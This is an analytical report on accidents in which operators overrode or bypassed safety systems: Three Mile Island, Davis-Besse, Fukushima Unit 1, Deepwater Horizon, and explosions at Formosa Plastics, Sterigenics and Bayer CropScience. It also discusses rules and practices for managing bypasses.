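The Kemeny Commission still held that falling pressure, with the coolant temperature roughly constant, should have clearly alerted the crew to a leak. The physics is correct, but the Commission's own findings about what the operators had learned to look for weaken this criticism of them. HSE's distinction between violations and mistakes is useful here, because the crew had no wish to break a rule or save time. They thought they were protecting the plant, so heavier punishment for disobedience would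 have made no difference.

### The damage

Soon after 5 a.m., the four large pumps that circulate water through the core began to shake because they were now pumping a mixture of water and steam. To protect the pumps, the operators shut two down at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. The water level in the reactor then fell below the top of the fuel. At 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened, someone closed a backup valve, called the *block valve*, in the same pipe, and the leak stopped. By then the core was severely damaged. Engineers who later examined it found that about half had melted.

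Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. The Kemeny Commission expected the release to have a negligible effect on people's physical health, and concluded that the main health effect had been mental stress. It also thought that if the crew had left the injection pumps on, they would have avoided the damage, and the stuck valve would have been little more than an inconvenience to the plant's owner.

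### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, operators at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had also cut back emergency cooling. On 24 September 1977, the relief valve there received nine signals to open and close within 40 seconds and then stuck open, according to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) record. The NRC later listed the cause as a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. The operator shut the reactor down by hand. Just over a minute later, the pressure had fallen to 1,600 pounds per square inch and high-pressure injection started automatically. The pressuriser level rose, and the operators stopped the injection.

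Davis-Besse escaped damage largely because its reactor was at low power. The NRC recorded that it was at 9.5% when the event began, so its fuel gave off far less heat afterwards than the fuel at Three Mile Island. The pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, but the crew realised that the valve was open and closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. At Three Mile Island this took more than two hours.

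Two crews at different plants cut back emergency cooling, which is good evidence against blaming the accident on one careless operator. It points to something the crews shared, such as their reactor designer, much of their training or a misleading gauge.

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo in November 1977 proposing clearer instructions for operators. In February 1978 his colleague Bert Dunn, who was responsible for analysing emergency cooling, warned that if the Davis-Besse reactor had been at full power, stopping the injection would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He wanted the company to tell its customers when they could safely stop the pumps. Staff in another part of the company objected that leaving the injection on might make the system go solid, the same fear that had led the Davis-Besse operators to stop it. They passed the question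 to a third group, and nobody had settled it by March 1979.

The NRC had also received warnings. One of its officials wrote in January 1978 that operators might make this error, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, had analysed how the level could rise as the pressure fell. Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC received his analysis, but according to the Kemeny Commission, neither passed a warning to the utilities before the accident. Even allowing for hindsight and the many memos a reactor designer produces that turn out not to matter, Dunn's warning stands out because it followed a real event in which operators had made the mistake. The delay is hard to excuse, because he was asking only for a change to written instructions.

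### A condenser switched off at Fukushima

Operators at Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi in Japan also shut off a working emergency cooling system, and they may have been following a rule. The *isolation condenser* takes steam from the reactor, cools it in pipes in a tank of water, and lets the condensed water flow back by gravity. It started automatically after the earthquake of 11 March 2011 and cooled the reactor quickly.

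According to the IAEA's report on the accident, the operators closed valves in both return lines at 15:03, 34 minutes before the tsunami arrived, to keep the reactor from cooling by more than 55°C an hour. This limit, set in the plant's technical specifications, helps protect metal parts from the stress of rapid temperature changes. TEPCO, the plant's owner, gives the same reason and adds that the operators judged one of the two condenser systems to be enough and began opening and closing a single valve to control the pressure.

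The Japanese parliament's commission on the accident (2012) was not persuaded. Several operators told it that they had stopped the condensers because the pressure was dropping fast and they wanted to check for a leaking pipe. On either account, closing the valves was reasonable because the operators could open them again. After the tsunami cut the power, they could no longer rely on reopening them, and they lost the instruments that showed whether the condenser was working.

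In December, TEPCO (2011) responded to a newspaper report that an analysis by the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization had found Unit 1 would not have melted down if the condenser had started running within an hour after the tsunami. If so, the failure to restart the condenser after the tsunami was decisive, and the closure at 15:03 would not by itself have caused the meltdown.

### Permission to depart from the licence

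The limit on cooling at Fukushima shows why a regulator might want to let operators break a rule in an emergency. A US reactor's licence comes with *technical specifications*, which set operating limits and say what safety equipment must be available. Nobody can write these to suit every accident. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982) records that the NRC's commissioners voted 5–0 in July 1982 to publish a proposed rule on the problem. In a letter to Congress, the NRC said the aim was to clarify that a plant could depart from its licence in an emergency to protect the public, and that it must report this promptly.

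The rule is now in paragraphs (x) and (y) of federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54. Paragraph (x) allows a plant to take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications when that action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety. It applies only if there is no immediately apparent way to provide adequate or equivalent protection within the rules.

Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator, who is qualified to direct the people at the controls, must approve the departure at an operating plant before anyone acts. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that this is the lowest rank that may approve. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* sets the same conditions for reactors licensed under the newer Part 53, except that at some of these plants a "generally licensed reactor operator" may give the approval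 instead.

In an emergency, the crew may have only minutes to act and does not have to ask the NRC first. A plant does need the NRC's agreement to avoid a power reduction or shutdown that its licence requires but that would not benefit safety. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes this separate arrangement, under which the regulator may decide not to enforce the requirement. Separating the two cases is a sensible way to keep schedule pressure out of the emergency rule. A crew could still call a production problem an emergency, but it would then have to defend that description in its report.

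The rule cannot prevent a mistaken diagnosis, because the second person who must give approval need not have any information that the first one lacks. If the rule had been in force at Three Mile Island and Frederick had thought he needed permission to cut the injection, he could have asked Zewe, who held a senior operator's licence and was in the control room. Zewe would have looked at the same rising gauge with much the same training, and would very probably have agreed.

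The crew would probably not have thought of asking anyway, because they believed they were following their procedures. The rule helps operators who have correctly understood an emergency but whose licence forbids the response it requires. It would not have helped at Fukushima at 15:03 either. Nobody in the control room knew that a tsunami was about to cut the power, so the crew saw no need to depart from a limit.

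In an April 1979 bulletin, the NRC responded to the error at Three Mile Island by giving operators of Babcock & Wilcox reactors a more specific instruction. Once high-pressure injection had started automatically, they were to leave it on until either the low-pressure pumps had taken over at a steady flow, or the injection had run for at least 20 minutes and the coolant was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure. Operators can check how far the coolant is below boiling from temperature and pressure readings, without first deciding whether there is a leak. At Three Mile Island, the coolant was boiling within six minutes, so the instruction would have required Frederick to leave both pumps running.

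## Deepwater Horizon, 2010: gas alarms inhibited on a drilling rig

In April 2010 the floating rig Deepwater Horizon was drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, about 40 miles off Louisiana. BP had hired the rig from Transocean, which owned and operated it. On the evening of 20 April, gas and oil surged up the well, and the gas exploded on board. Eleven of the 126 people on the rig died, and the rig sank two days later. The well leaked for 87 days.

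At a federal hearing in July 2010, the rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that managers had kept an alarm from sounding so that false alarms would not wake the crew. Fox News reported that this was why the alarm failed to go off in the emergency. The first volume of the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking*, which covers the explosions, the fire and the evacuation, describes gas protections that were more complicated than these accounts suggest.

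### From the detectors to the engines

Detectors around the rig sensed flammable gas, toxic gas, heat, smoke or flame. When one detected something, a light and a sound came on at the main panel on the bridge and at two smaller panels, one at the driller's work station and one in the engine control room. Someone at one of the panels acknowledged the alarm and sent a colleague to investigate.

The crew had to take the remaining steps by hand. Someone in one of those three places had to switch on the *general alarm*, which sent everyone on board to their emergency stations. Standard procedure was to sound it once two gas detectors had gone off. The bridge could also activate an *emergency shutdown* that stopped the engines. A New York Times account, reposted online as *Fire and Chaos at Sea*, adds that the shutdown system could turn off ventilation fans and electrical equipment, which would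 have slowed the flow of gas and removed possible sources of a spark.

The crew had little time for any of this. Investigators estimated that the gas would ignite at concentrations of 5% to 14% in air, and that a cloud in this range formed over several decks within minutes.

Stopping the engines would also have carried a risk. The rig was not anchored, so it relied on thrusters powered by the engines to stay over the well. A long pipe called the riser connected it to the wellhead on the seabed. Without engines, the rig could have drifted and damaged the riser or its connection to the well. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the decision to a person, as long as that person knows when to stop the engines.

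### Detectors set not to wake the crew

Williams testified that the crew routinely kept some detectors inhibited. Claims Journal (2010) quoted his explanation that managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning" by false alarms.

It is unclear which alarm this setting silenced. The Coast Guard investigators wrote only that "no alarm would sound", which could include the one on the bridge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says*, the panel would indicate a problem but the general alarm would stay silent. Konrad (2010) argued in *Critical Alarms*, on the shipping news site gCaptain, that the crew had inhibited the alarms but continued to monitor them. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* made a similar point when it objected to the Coast Guard's wording, saying that the bridge crew could still see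 the warning on their panel.

Inhibiting a detector could have kept the general alarm from sounding only if the alarm did not always have to be switched on by hand. In a statement quoted in NBC News' *Worker*, Transocean said that rig workers could change the general alarm's settings so that it did not sound unnecessarily whenever one of hundreds of local alarms went off. In another setting, then, some detectors could probably trigger the general alarm automatically, and the rig's managers had probably chosen to rely on a person instead.

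### A shutdown in bypass at the drill shack

Williams also described a bypass at the *drill shack*, the enclosure from which the driller ran operations on the drill floor. The shack contained a control panel for the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can close the well. The panel's electrical equipment could have ignited gas, so the designers kept gas out by holding the air inside the panel at a higher pressure than the air outside. If the pressure fell, an interlock cut off the panel's electricity.

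When someone held the drill shack door open for too long, the pressure inside dropped. If the panel then lost its own pressure, the interlock shut it down, and the crew had to clear and restart it. To avoid these interruptions, they put the interlock in continuous bypass, which kept the panel powered even if gas entered.

Williams said that a Transocean subsea supervisor reprimanded him when he took the device out of bypass. In Williams's account, reported by the Los Angeles Times, the supervisor said, "The damn thing has been in bypass for five years", and added that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass". If Williams remembered this correctly, the supervisor was using how long the device had been bypassed to justify bypassing it, an example of the normalisation of deviance.

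News reports disagreed about what the device was. The Los Angeles Times called it a valve that cut off the flow of natural gas, while Fox News described a system for removing gas from the drill shack. The Coast Guard identified it as the shutdown on the blowout preventer's panel, and its version is more reliable because it cited pages of the hearing transcript. The remark about the fleet is weaker evidence than the account of the bypass on this rig, because Williams was repeating what someone else had told him and one supervisor's comment cannot establish how other rigs operated.

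A crew that is losing control of a well needs the blowout preventer's controls, and an interlock that turns them off at that moment could make matters worse. This is a possible safety argument for the bypass, although the investigators did not report that the crew had made it. The second panel on the bridge weakens the argument. The risk would also have been a reason to change the design openly, for example by adding a warning before the power went off. Leaving the interlock in bypass for years left the problem of gas reaching the equipment unsolved.

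A similar protection next to the drill floor seems to have worked. A contractor who monitored the returning drilling fluid, or *mud*, sat in a pressurised unit that was supposed to lose power if gas got in. He testified that he smelled gas and heard a whistling noise, and then his lights went out. He attributed the outage to the gas, but his account does not prove that the shutdown worked, because the explosions soon cut power to the whole rig.

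### Air inlets that nobody had bypassed

The engine rooms drew their air from inlets on the main deck. Engines 3 and 6 were running that night. The chief mechanic estimated that the inlets for engine room 3 were 15 to 20 feet (4.5 to 6 metres) from the drill floor, and those for engine room 6 about 25 to 30 feet away. Gas detectors in the inlets raised an alarm on the bridge, but they were not set to stop the engines or close the dampers that would have shut out the gas.

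This arrangement required no bypass, because the rig's settings did not include an automatic shutdown. The international code that governed the rig's design did not clearly call for one. The engine rooms also had no special protection against sparks, because the designers had not classed them as places where flammable gas might be present.

Gas can also make a diesel engine run faster by adding to its fuel. Each engine had devices to stop it at 13%, 15% and 18% above its normal speed, and valves that could cut off its air. But crew members heard the engines speed up just before the explosion there. Investigators could not determine why these devices had not prevented it, because the engines were at the bottom of the Gulf.

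### Williams's testimony and Transocean's denial

Williams testified on 23 July 2010 that he had discovered the inhibited alarm about a year earlier, so the practice may have begun before that. He had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion. He was told that the rig's *offshore installation manager* (the person in charge while the rig was connected to the well) and everyone below wanted to keep false alarms from waking people.

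Transocean replied the same day. It said the rig had "hundreds of individual fire and gas alarms", all tested, in good condition, "not bypassed" and monitored from the bridge, where a person sounded the general alarm when conditions required it. The company said this arrangement was neither an oversight nor done for convenience, and argued that "repeated false alarms increase risk and decrease rig safety".

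The company also released part of an inspection report from that April. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*, the inspectors found no gas detectors "in fault or inhibited condition, other than units being serviced". The company provided statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms.

Both sides had a financial interest in the dispute. Williams had sued Transocean on 29 April, nine days after the explosion, and evidence of disabled safety equipment could help his case. Transocean faced claims over the deaths, the injuries and the oil spill. But they disagreed less than their statements suggest. Transocean denied that anyone had bypassed individual detectors, but it accepted that rig workers could keep the general alarm from sounding automatically, and defended the practice. Crew members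 could also have heard alarms on the panels while the general alarm was silent.

The inspection extract is evidence against Williams's account of the detectors, but it describes only their state during the inspection, and crew members could change the settings afterwards. If they inhibited detectors mainly at night, which would fit the stated purpose, a daytime inspector could have found all of them in normal mode. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

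A September 2009 audit for BP gives Williams some support. The auditors found two flammable-gas detectors and seven fire-detection devices out of order. The fire and gas panel in the drill shack showed several faults and an override, which the Coast Guard concluded made the system inoperable. The driller and assistant driller on duty had not noticed. Williams also told the hearing that many of the rig's detectors were faulty. The audit does not show the equipment's condition seven months later, but it makes Transocean's claim that everything was in good order harder to accept without proof.

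In the executive summary, the investigators wrote that a number of gas detectors "were bypassed or inoperable" at the time of the explosions, but in the conclusions to Chapter 1 they wrote only that detectors "may have been". The cautious wording is better supported, since nobody could inspect the panel after the rig sank. In a section of Chapter 1 on the decisions that contributed to the failure of the rig's systems, the investigators included the bypass at the drill shack and the failure to shut down the engines, but not the inhibited detectors.

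### What the bridge knew

At about 21:50, an officer on the bridge felt the rig jolt. The panel showed alarms for flammable gas on the drill floor and in the *shaker house*, where machines sift rock from the drilling mud. A more senior officer turned a camera towards the drill floor and saw mud shooting out. Someone on the drill floor telephoned to report a "well control situation". The first explosion followed immediately, on or near the drill floor.

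More gas alarms came on. The senior officer called the shaker house to warn the people there, but nobody answered. Someone in the engine control room called to ask what was happening, but the officer who took the call did not mention the gas or advise stopping the engines. A second, more violent explosion then occurred in or beside engine room 3 and cut the rig's main electrical power.

The bridge therefore had a warning from the detectors before the first explosion and more warnings before the second, but it had no procedure for using them to protect the engines. The officer could have activated the emergency shutdown from where she was, but nobody had trained her to do so. The investigators thought immediate action might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine-room area, though they acknowledged the danger of letting the rig drift.

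There was, however, a rule for when to sound the general alarm. The New York Times account quoted in RedState's *NYT on the Deepwater Horizon Disaster* (2010) identifies the officer as Andrea Fleytas, a 23-year-old facing her first well-control emergency. She said she had learned to sound the alarm immediately if two or more sensors detected gas, and knew she had to do it by hand, but she sounded it only after the explosions.

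The number of alarms probably contributed to the delay. The ABA Journal, summarising the newspaper's account, reported that warning lights so overwhelmed the bridge crew that they failed to sound the general alarm and lost critical minutes. Her colleague, identified in the account as Keplinger, said he kept trying to silence the alarms so he could think. Operators at Three Mile Island had faced a similar problem.

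Responsibility was also unclear. The rig's operations manual made the installation manager responsible for sounding the general alarm as an emergency worsened, but he was in his cabin. The captain was on the bridge, giving a tour to visiting executives from BP and Transocean. The Coast Guard suggested that the executives' presence might explain why the crew did not follow the emergency procedures. This explanation is more convincing for the senior drilling staff, whom the tour had taken away from the drill floor, than for a young officer faced with many alarms.

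### Whether the general alarm could have saved the eleven

If the detectors could have triggered the general alarm automatically, the inhibited setting removed a backup for an overloaded officer. Without that setting, the alarm might have sounded before the first explosion without anyone pressing the button. This is the strongest argument that the setting did harm, but its strength depends on how much time people would have gained and where they were.

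All eleven of the dead were last seen in working areas, so they were not the sleepers whom the setting was meant to leave undisturbed. Their last known locations were as follows:

| Last known location | Number | What an earlier general alarm might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Drill floor | 4 | Probably little, because people there already knew about the blowout |
| Crane deck | 1 | Uncertain |
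| Shaker house | 2 | Possibly a chance to leave |
| Mud pump room | 4 | Possibly a chance to leave |

People on the drill floor had already reported the emergency to the bridge, so they would have learned nothing new from a general alarm. The drilling crew also had a reason to stay, because they were trying to close the well.

The alarm might have mattered more to the six people in the shaker house and the mud pump room. The walls between them and the drill floor could slow an ordinary fire but offered little protection against an explosion. Two of the four in the pump room were assistant drillers, who may already have known about the blowout. The Coast Guard's account doesn't establish whether the others had time to reach safety, because it places the jolt, the first gas alarms and the first explosion all at about 21:50.

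An earlier alarm could also have helped some of the 16 injured people, but it could have sent others into danger, depending partly on which assembly point they went to. One of the indoor assembly areas was beside the galley, and a crane operator who went there after the explosions found it had collapsed. Four of the injured had been in the galley or the hallway outside it.

Stopping the engines would have removed one likely source of ignition but might not have prevented the explosion on the drill floor. The emergency shutdown could also have turned off other electrical equipment, but the bridge may not have had time to activate it before the first explosion. A lawyer defending Fleytas said that explosions were "all but inevitable" with so much gas. The investigators' findings partly support this, since sparks in several places could have ignited the gas.

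The drill-shack bypass could have contributed more directly to the first explosion, because the equipment it left energised was close to where that explosion began. This would have required the panel to lose its air pressure, gas to get in, and the equipment to produce a spark. The investigators could not establish that any of these things happened. An audit days earlier had found other electrical equipment on the rig in "bad condition", so the spark could have come from somewhere else.

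The earliest warnings were the abnormal pressures that the drilling crew saw in the pipe leading to the well between about 21:00 and 21:50. Recognising these as a sign that gas and oil were entering the well could have given the crew far more time than any alarm that depended on gas reaching the deck.

### Sleep, false alarms and the schedule

Williams and Transocean gave consistent reasons for inhibiting the alarms. Williams said managers wanted to prevent false alarms from waking people, and Transocean argued in its defence that the general alarm should not sound unnecessarily. On a rig with hundreds of detectors, even a low rate of false alarms per detector can wake the crew often, and tired workers are a safety risk. The managers' aim was reasonable, but their solution relied on someone on the bridge to sound the general alarm when that person was busiest.

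Nothing in Williams's account connects the inhibited alarms with cost and schedule pressure on the Macondo well. He had found them inhibited about nine months before the explosion, and the managers' reason would have applied on any well. The law firm Morrow & Sheppard's *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part II* summarises a 2014 court opinion as finding that BP was under financial pressure to finish the well quickly, which may help explain decisions about the well itself.

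If the drill-shack bypass really had lasted five years, the late schedule of one well could not have caused it. Broader production pressure fits better. The crew wanted to avoid interruptions to equipment they needed for drilling, and a shutdown caused by an open door delayed them without making anyone safer.

Cost may have contributed indirectly to the decision to inhibit the alarms. Poorly maintained detectors can raise more false alarms, and Williams described overdue maintenance and faulty equipment. If repairs would have reduced the false alarms, inhibiting the detectors was a cheaper way to stop them. This is plausible, but the investigators did not measure how often false alarms sounded or trace them to missed maintenance. The evidence supports the wish to keep false alarms from waking the crew much more strongly than it supports cost as the motive.

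### Rules and inspections

Deepwater Horizon was registered in the Marshall Islands and built to a 1989 international code for mobile drilling rigs. The code let the country of registration decide whether the gas detection and alarm system was satisfactory. It gave no guidance on how many detectors a rig needed, what level of gas should set them off, or whether they should stop equipment as well as sound an alarm. The Coast Guard found that the 2009 revision of the code had not corrected these omissions.

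Inspections did not make up for the lack of detail. The Marshall Islands relied on private organisations to inspect the rig rather than sending its own officials. US Coast Guard inspectors examined it in July 2009, recorded its fire systems and ventilation as satisfactory, and issued a two-year certificate. Their records did not identify exactly which systems they had tested. Two months later, BP's auditors found the broken detectors and the override. In December, the American Bureau of Shipping inspected the rig for the Marshall Islands and reported no deficiencies.

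The investigators recommended more detailed international guidance on gas alarms, including which shutdowns should be automatic and which should be manual. This would address the lack of a procedure for stopping the engines. It would help less with inhibited detectors, because a crew can change the settings after an inspector has tested the equipment and left. To detect such changes, an inspector would need a record of who approved each bypass, why, and when it was due to end. With such a record for the drill shack, someone would have had to renew the bypass or repair the problem long before five years had passed.

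## Three chemical plants: overrides used to save time

Designers of chemical plants sometimes build an override into a safeguard because they foresee that someone will need to bypass it. Three American plants had explosions between 2004 and 2008 after staff bypassed a safeguard with no emergency to justify it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, reported on all three.

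### The emergency air hose at Formosa Plastics

Formosa Plastics made PVC at Illiopolis, Illinois, from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer and can ignite at concentrations in air between 3.6% and 33%. Operators heated it under pressure in large reactors and drained each finished batch through a valve at the bottom. An interlock held this valve shut when the pressure exceeded 10 pounds per square inch, because opening it on a running reactor would release vinyl chloride into the building.

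The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) explains why operators could bypass the interlock. If a reaction began to run out of control and operators could not stop it with cooling, chemicals or venting, they were to connect the reactor to an empty one. The interlock would block this transfer because the pressure would be far above 10 pounds. Borden Chemical, which owned the plant until 2002, fitted air hoses with quick-connect ends so that an operator could disconnect the valve from its controls and open it with an emergency air supply. One aim was to avoid venting vinyl chloride outdoors, which the company would have had to report to regulators.

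A supervisor had to authorise each use of the hose but did not have to watch. Anyone could reach it, and no light or alarm showed that someone had connected it.

On the night of 23 April 2004, an operator was cleaning reactor D306. The valve controls were on the floor below, where reactor D310 stood in the same position within its own group of four. D310 was full and running at an estimated pressure of 70 pounds per square inch. Shortly after 10:30 p.m. its contents, including about 15,000 pounds (6,800 kilograms) of vinyl chloride, began to pour onto the floor. Operators upstairs tried to lower the pressure, probably because they thought something had broken. Within about five minutes the vinyl chloride cloud exploded. Five workers died and three were seriously injured. The company had not rebuilt the plant when the Board reported three years later.

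The Board concluded that the man cleaning D306 "likely opened the bottom valve on an operating reactor", D310. Investigators found D310's normal air hoses disconnected and the emergency hose attached, which is strong evidence that someone bypassed the interlock. The man died, so the Board had to infer his reasons. D306 was ready to be drained, so investigators reasoned that he had gone to D310 by mistake, found that the valve would not open, and assumed it was faulty. He would have thought he was draining dirty water.

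The position of the bottom valve on D306 fits this account less well. It was already open, so a man who thought he was at D306 should have needed to open only the drain valve. Finding the bottom valve closed might have made him realize that he was in the wrong place. But the cleaning procedure allowed for either position at that stage, and he may not have remembered how he had left the valve. The evidence that he had no permission comes from the shift supervisor, whom he should have asked. The confusion of the operators upstairs supports what the supervisor said, though it shows only that they had not heard about the bypass.

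Work that night was normal, and the Board did not describe any urgent deadline. The pressure came from how inconvenient it was to check whether a reactor was running. The lower floor had no display showing this, and operators did not normally carry radios, so the man would have had to climb the stairs. Formosa had also abolished the group leaders when it bought the plant. They were experienced workers who knew when the bypass was appropriate, and their removal left one shift supervisor for the whole plant.

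The company had several warnings. In 1992, a Borden team recommended that a supervisor witness every interlock bypass and that the hose system require a supervisor's key, but Borden adopted neither measure. In 1999, another team considered an earlier case in which someone had emptied a running reactor by mistake, but decided that the interlock, written procedures and training were sufficient protection. In June 2003, an operator at Formosa's plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, went to the wrong reactor and released about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride, which did not ignite.

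About 60 days before the explosion, an operator at Illiopolis itself used the emergency hose without permission and transferred the contents of a running reactor. Managers retrained the operators and set a deadline of 1 April for redesigning the bypass. Staff met several times but could not agree on a design, and the deadline passed 22 days before the explosion.

### The password at Sterigenics

Sterigenics used ethylene oxide to sterilise medical products in Ontario, California. This toxic gas burns at any concentration above 2.6% in air, even when pure. A computer filled a sealed chamber with the gas to about 40%, held it there, and pumped much of it out. The computer then flushed the chamber repeatedly with nitrogen or air, a step called *gas washing*. Afterwards an operator opened the door about six inches, which also opened a duct to a pollution-control device with a naked flame.

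The flame was there because California required the plant to remove ethylene oxide from this exhaust. Federal regulators had suspended a similar requirement in 1997, after explosions at other sterilising plants. At Ontario, gas washing was the main protection against an explosive mixture reaching the flame.

Operators could abort a cycle by pressing a button, and the computer would then pump out the gas and wash the chamber. They needed a manager's password to change the sequence in any other way or to override the interlocks on the chamber door. The designers had thus made it easier to end a cycle early by the safe method.

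According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Sterigenics* (2006), Chamber 7 failed to take in gas properly at about 1:30 a.m. on 19 August 2004. Two technicians took over in the morning and could not find a fault. A final test with 125 pounds (57 kilograms) of gas went normally. Eager to return the chamber to production, they asked the maintenance supervisor whether they could skip the washes. He agreed and told one of them the password.

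Minutes later, the technician opened the door. Gas alarms sounded nearby, but too late for anyone to shut down the flame. The gas ignited, and the fire travelled back along the duct and blew both doors off the chamber. Flying glass cut four people in the control room, and the plant lost nine months of production. By luck, nobody was around the chambers, where three to seven people normally worked during a shift.

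The supervisor and the technician told investigators they had believed the first pump-out removed all the gas. They thought the washes were for removing gas that had soaked into the products, and this chamber contained no products. The first pump-out removes only 55% to 60% of the gas. If it removed 60% of the 125 pounds, 50 pounds remained, which matches one of the two figures in the report. The other figure is 40 pounds.

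The Board estimated the gas concentration in the chamber at 18%. As a backup, the plant mixed the exhaust with four times as much air from elsewhere in the building. Even with perfect mixing, this would have lowered the concentration only to 3.6%, still above the 2.6% needed for it to burn. The dilution system worked only if the washes had already removed most of the gas.

Here the Board could interview the people involved, and one of the two root causes it named was that "Employees did not understand the hazards associated with the process." People who have caused an explosion have a reason to claim ignorance, but their colleagues held the same belief. Of the ten employees interviewed, only managers and senior engineers knew that an empty chamber needed washing. The training materials warned against skipping the washes, but the only session that had explained how much gas remained was in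 1997, before the supervisor joined. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Final Report in 2004 Explosion at Sterigenics International Facility* (2006) blamed the company for giving the supervisor authority over safety systems without making sure he understood the danger.

In an earlier accident, in November 1997, an operator at a plant in Vernon, Los Angeles, which then had the same owner as Ontario, confused two chambers and opened one that was full of gas. The gas exploded but injured nobody. The company's investigators recommended changes at all its plants, including instruments to measure gas in the chambers. Managers decided that the accident could not happen at Ontario because its automated chambers would not open in the middle of a cycle. Formosa's managers had similarly dismissed the Baton Rouge release because their own valve had an interlock and the one at Baton Rouge did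 not. In both cases, managers assumed that a safeguard would prevent an accident, although their own staff could switch it off.

Sterigenics managers also said no accurate and safe instrument existed for measuring the gas. The Board found a manufacturer that sold a suitable one. Sterigenics already had its own microwave device on some of its sterilisers, but not on Chamber 7.

### The restart at Bayer CropScience

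At Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, operators fed waste liquid containing methomyl, an insecticide, into a heated vessel called the *residue treater*, where the methomyl broke down and gave off more heat. The liquid could contain up to about 22% methomyl, but the vessel's pressure-relief system was adequate for no more than 1% in the vessel. The operators therefore had to put in clean solvent and heat it before adding any waste, so that the solvent diluted the methomyl and the heat broke it down.

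The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes a restart on 28 August 2008, after a long shutdown in which Bayer replaced the vessel and the control system. Staff pumped waste into the vessel before it held clean solvent at the required temperature. Faulty equipment earlier in the process had also left much more methomyl than usual in the waste.

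The pressure began to rise, and at about 10:25 p.m. the control room asked two workers to find out why. Deposits often blocked the unit's vent pipe and raised the pressure, and operators cleared them with steam, so the two men may have expected a blockage. The vessel burst about ten minutes later as they approached it, and both died, one after 41 days in hospital.

The fire burned for more than four hours, and officials told about 40,000 people to stay indoors. Debris hit the steel shield around a tank 70 feet (21 metres) away, but the tank survived. It held methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984. Bayer said the fire had consumed all the toxic chemicals, but nobody could establish what had escaped because the relevant air monitors were out of service.

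The Board found that the runaway reaction "resulted from deviation from the written start-up procedures, including bypassing critical safety devices". Its summary then lists five causes, which do not include the bypass: an inadequate review before the restart, poor training on the new controls, malfunctioning equipment, waste fed in too early, and too much methomyl. The bypass therefore seems to have been one of several failures, and to have allowed the others to affect the vessel.

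Press accounts of the report gave the bypass more prominence. Safety News Alert's *Pressure on production factored into fatal explosion* described intentional overriding as a principal cause, and a summary on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre website added that the overridden system was meant to prevent a runaway reaction. Safety News Alert and Safety+Health both attributed the timing of the restart to production pressure. According to Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast*, Bayer restarted the unit before staff had finished setting its valves because it was under pressure to resume making pesticide.

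Bayer had the most carefully designed override of the three plants. Its new control system showed the status of every safety interlock on a colour-coded display, and bypassing one required a password that the operators at the control desk did not have. Like Formosa, Bayer had removed a layer of supervision. Between 2004 and 2007, it replaced its shift supervisors with self-directed teams, whose technical adviser worked days and took questions by telephone at night. The Board found that the control room had too little technical expertise during the restart.

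### How a plant should manage a bypass

Process plants have an international standard for automatic safety systems, IEC 61511, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged Formosa against older guidance. In 1993, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, advised plants to have a formal policy on bypassing interlocks and written procedures that require:

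- analysis of whether the method of bypassing is appropriate;
- monitoring of the process while the interlock is off;
- a time limit;
- a written record, and notice to everyone affected.

The Board also cited a textbook that recommends keyed switches or passwords, and criticised Formosa because its bypasses gave no visible indication. After the explosion, Formosa's three other American PVC plants adopted a stricter system. A manager had to sign a written permit, staff had to name an alternative safeguard, and someone had to reconsider each bypass every 24 hours.

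The table compares the three accidents with four of these steps.

| Step | Formosa | Sterigenics | Bayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis beforehand | Apparently none | Staff discussed it, but from a false belief about the gas | The Board found temporary changes that nobody had evaluated |
| Approval by another person | Required, but apparently not requested | The maintenance supervisor agreed | Desk operators did not have the password |
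| Monitoring during the bypass | No display of reactor status on the lower floor | No instrument measured the gas in the chamber | Too little expertise in the control room |
| Visible indication | None | Staff knew they had skipped the washes, but not that gas remained | The display showed the status of every safety interlock |

Formosa lacked nearly everything on the list. Sterigenics required a password and a supervisor's approval, but they didn't help because the supervisor shared the technicians' mistake. A gas reading would have helped more than another approval. Similarly, a second approver at Three Mile Island would probably have shared the operator's mistake. At Bayer, the controls on the override looked sound, and the clearest failure was that nobody properly evaluated the changes before the restart.

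A time limit on bypasses would not have helped at Formosa or Sterigenics, where the harm came within minutes. Time limits are for bypasses that people forget or get used to, such as the one that reportedly lasted five years on the Deepwater Horizon. Formosa also had bypasses that could have been neglected in this way. Maintenance workers used loose wooden blocks to keep the water-spray system from starting, and a toggle switch to disable the gas detectors. The switch's position was the only sign that the detectors were off.

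The Board thought that a permit system, combined with physical control of the air hoses, would likely have prevented the Formosa explosion. The physical control probably matters more. An operator who thinks he is freeing a stuck valve on a reactor full of water may not see why he needs a permit. But he cannot use a locked hose without finding someone to unlock it, and that person may ask which reactor he means.

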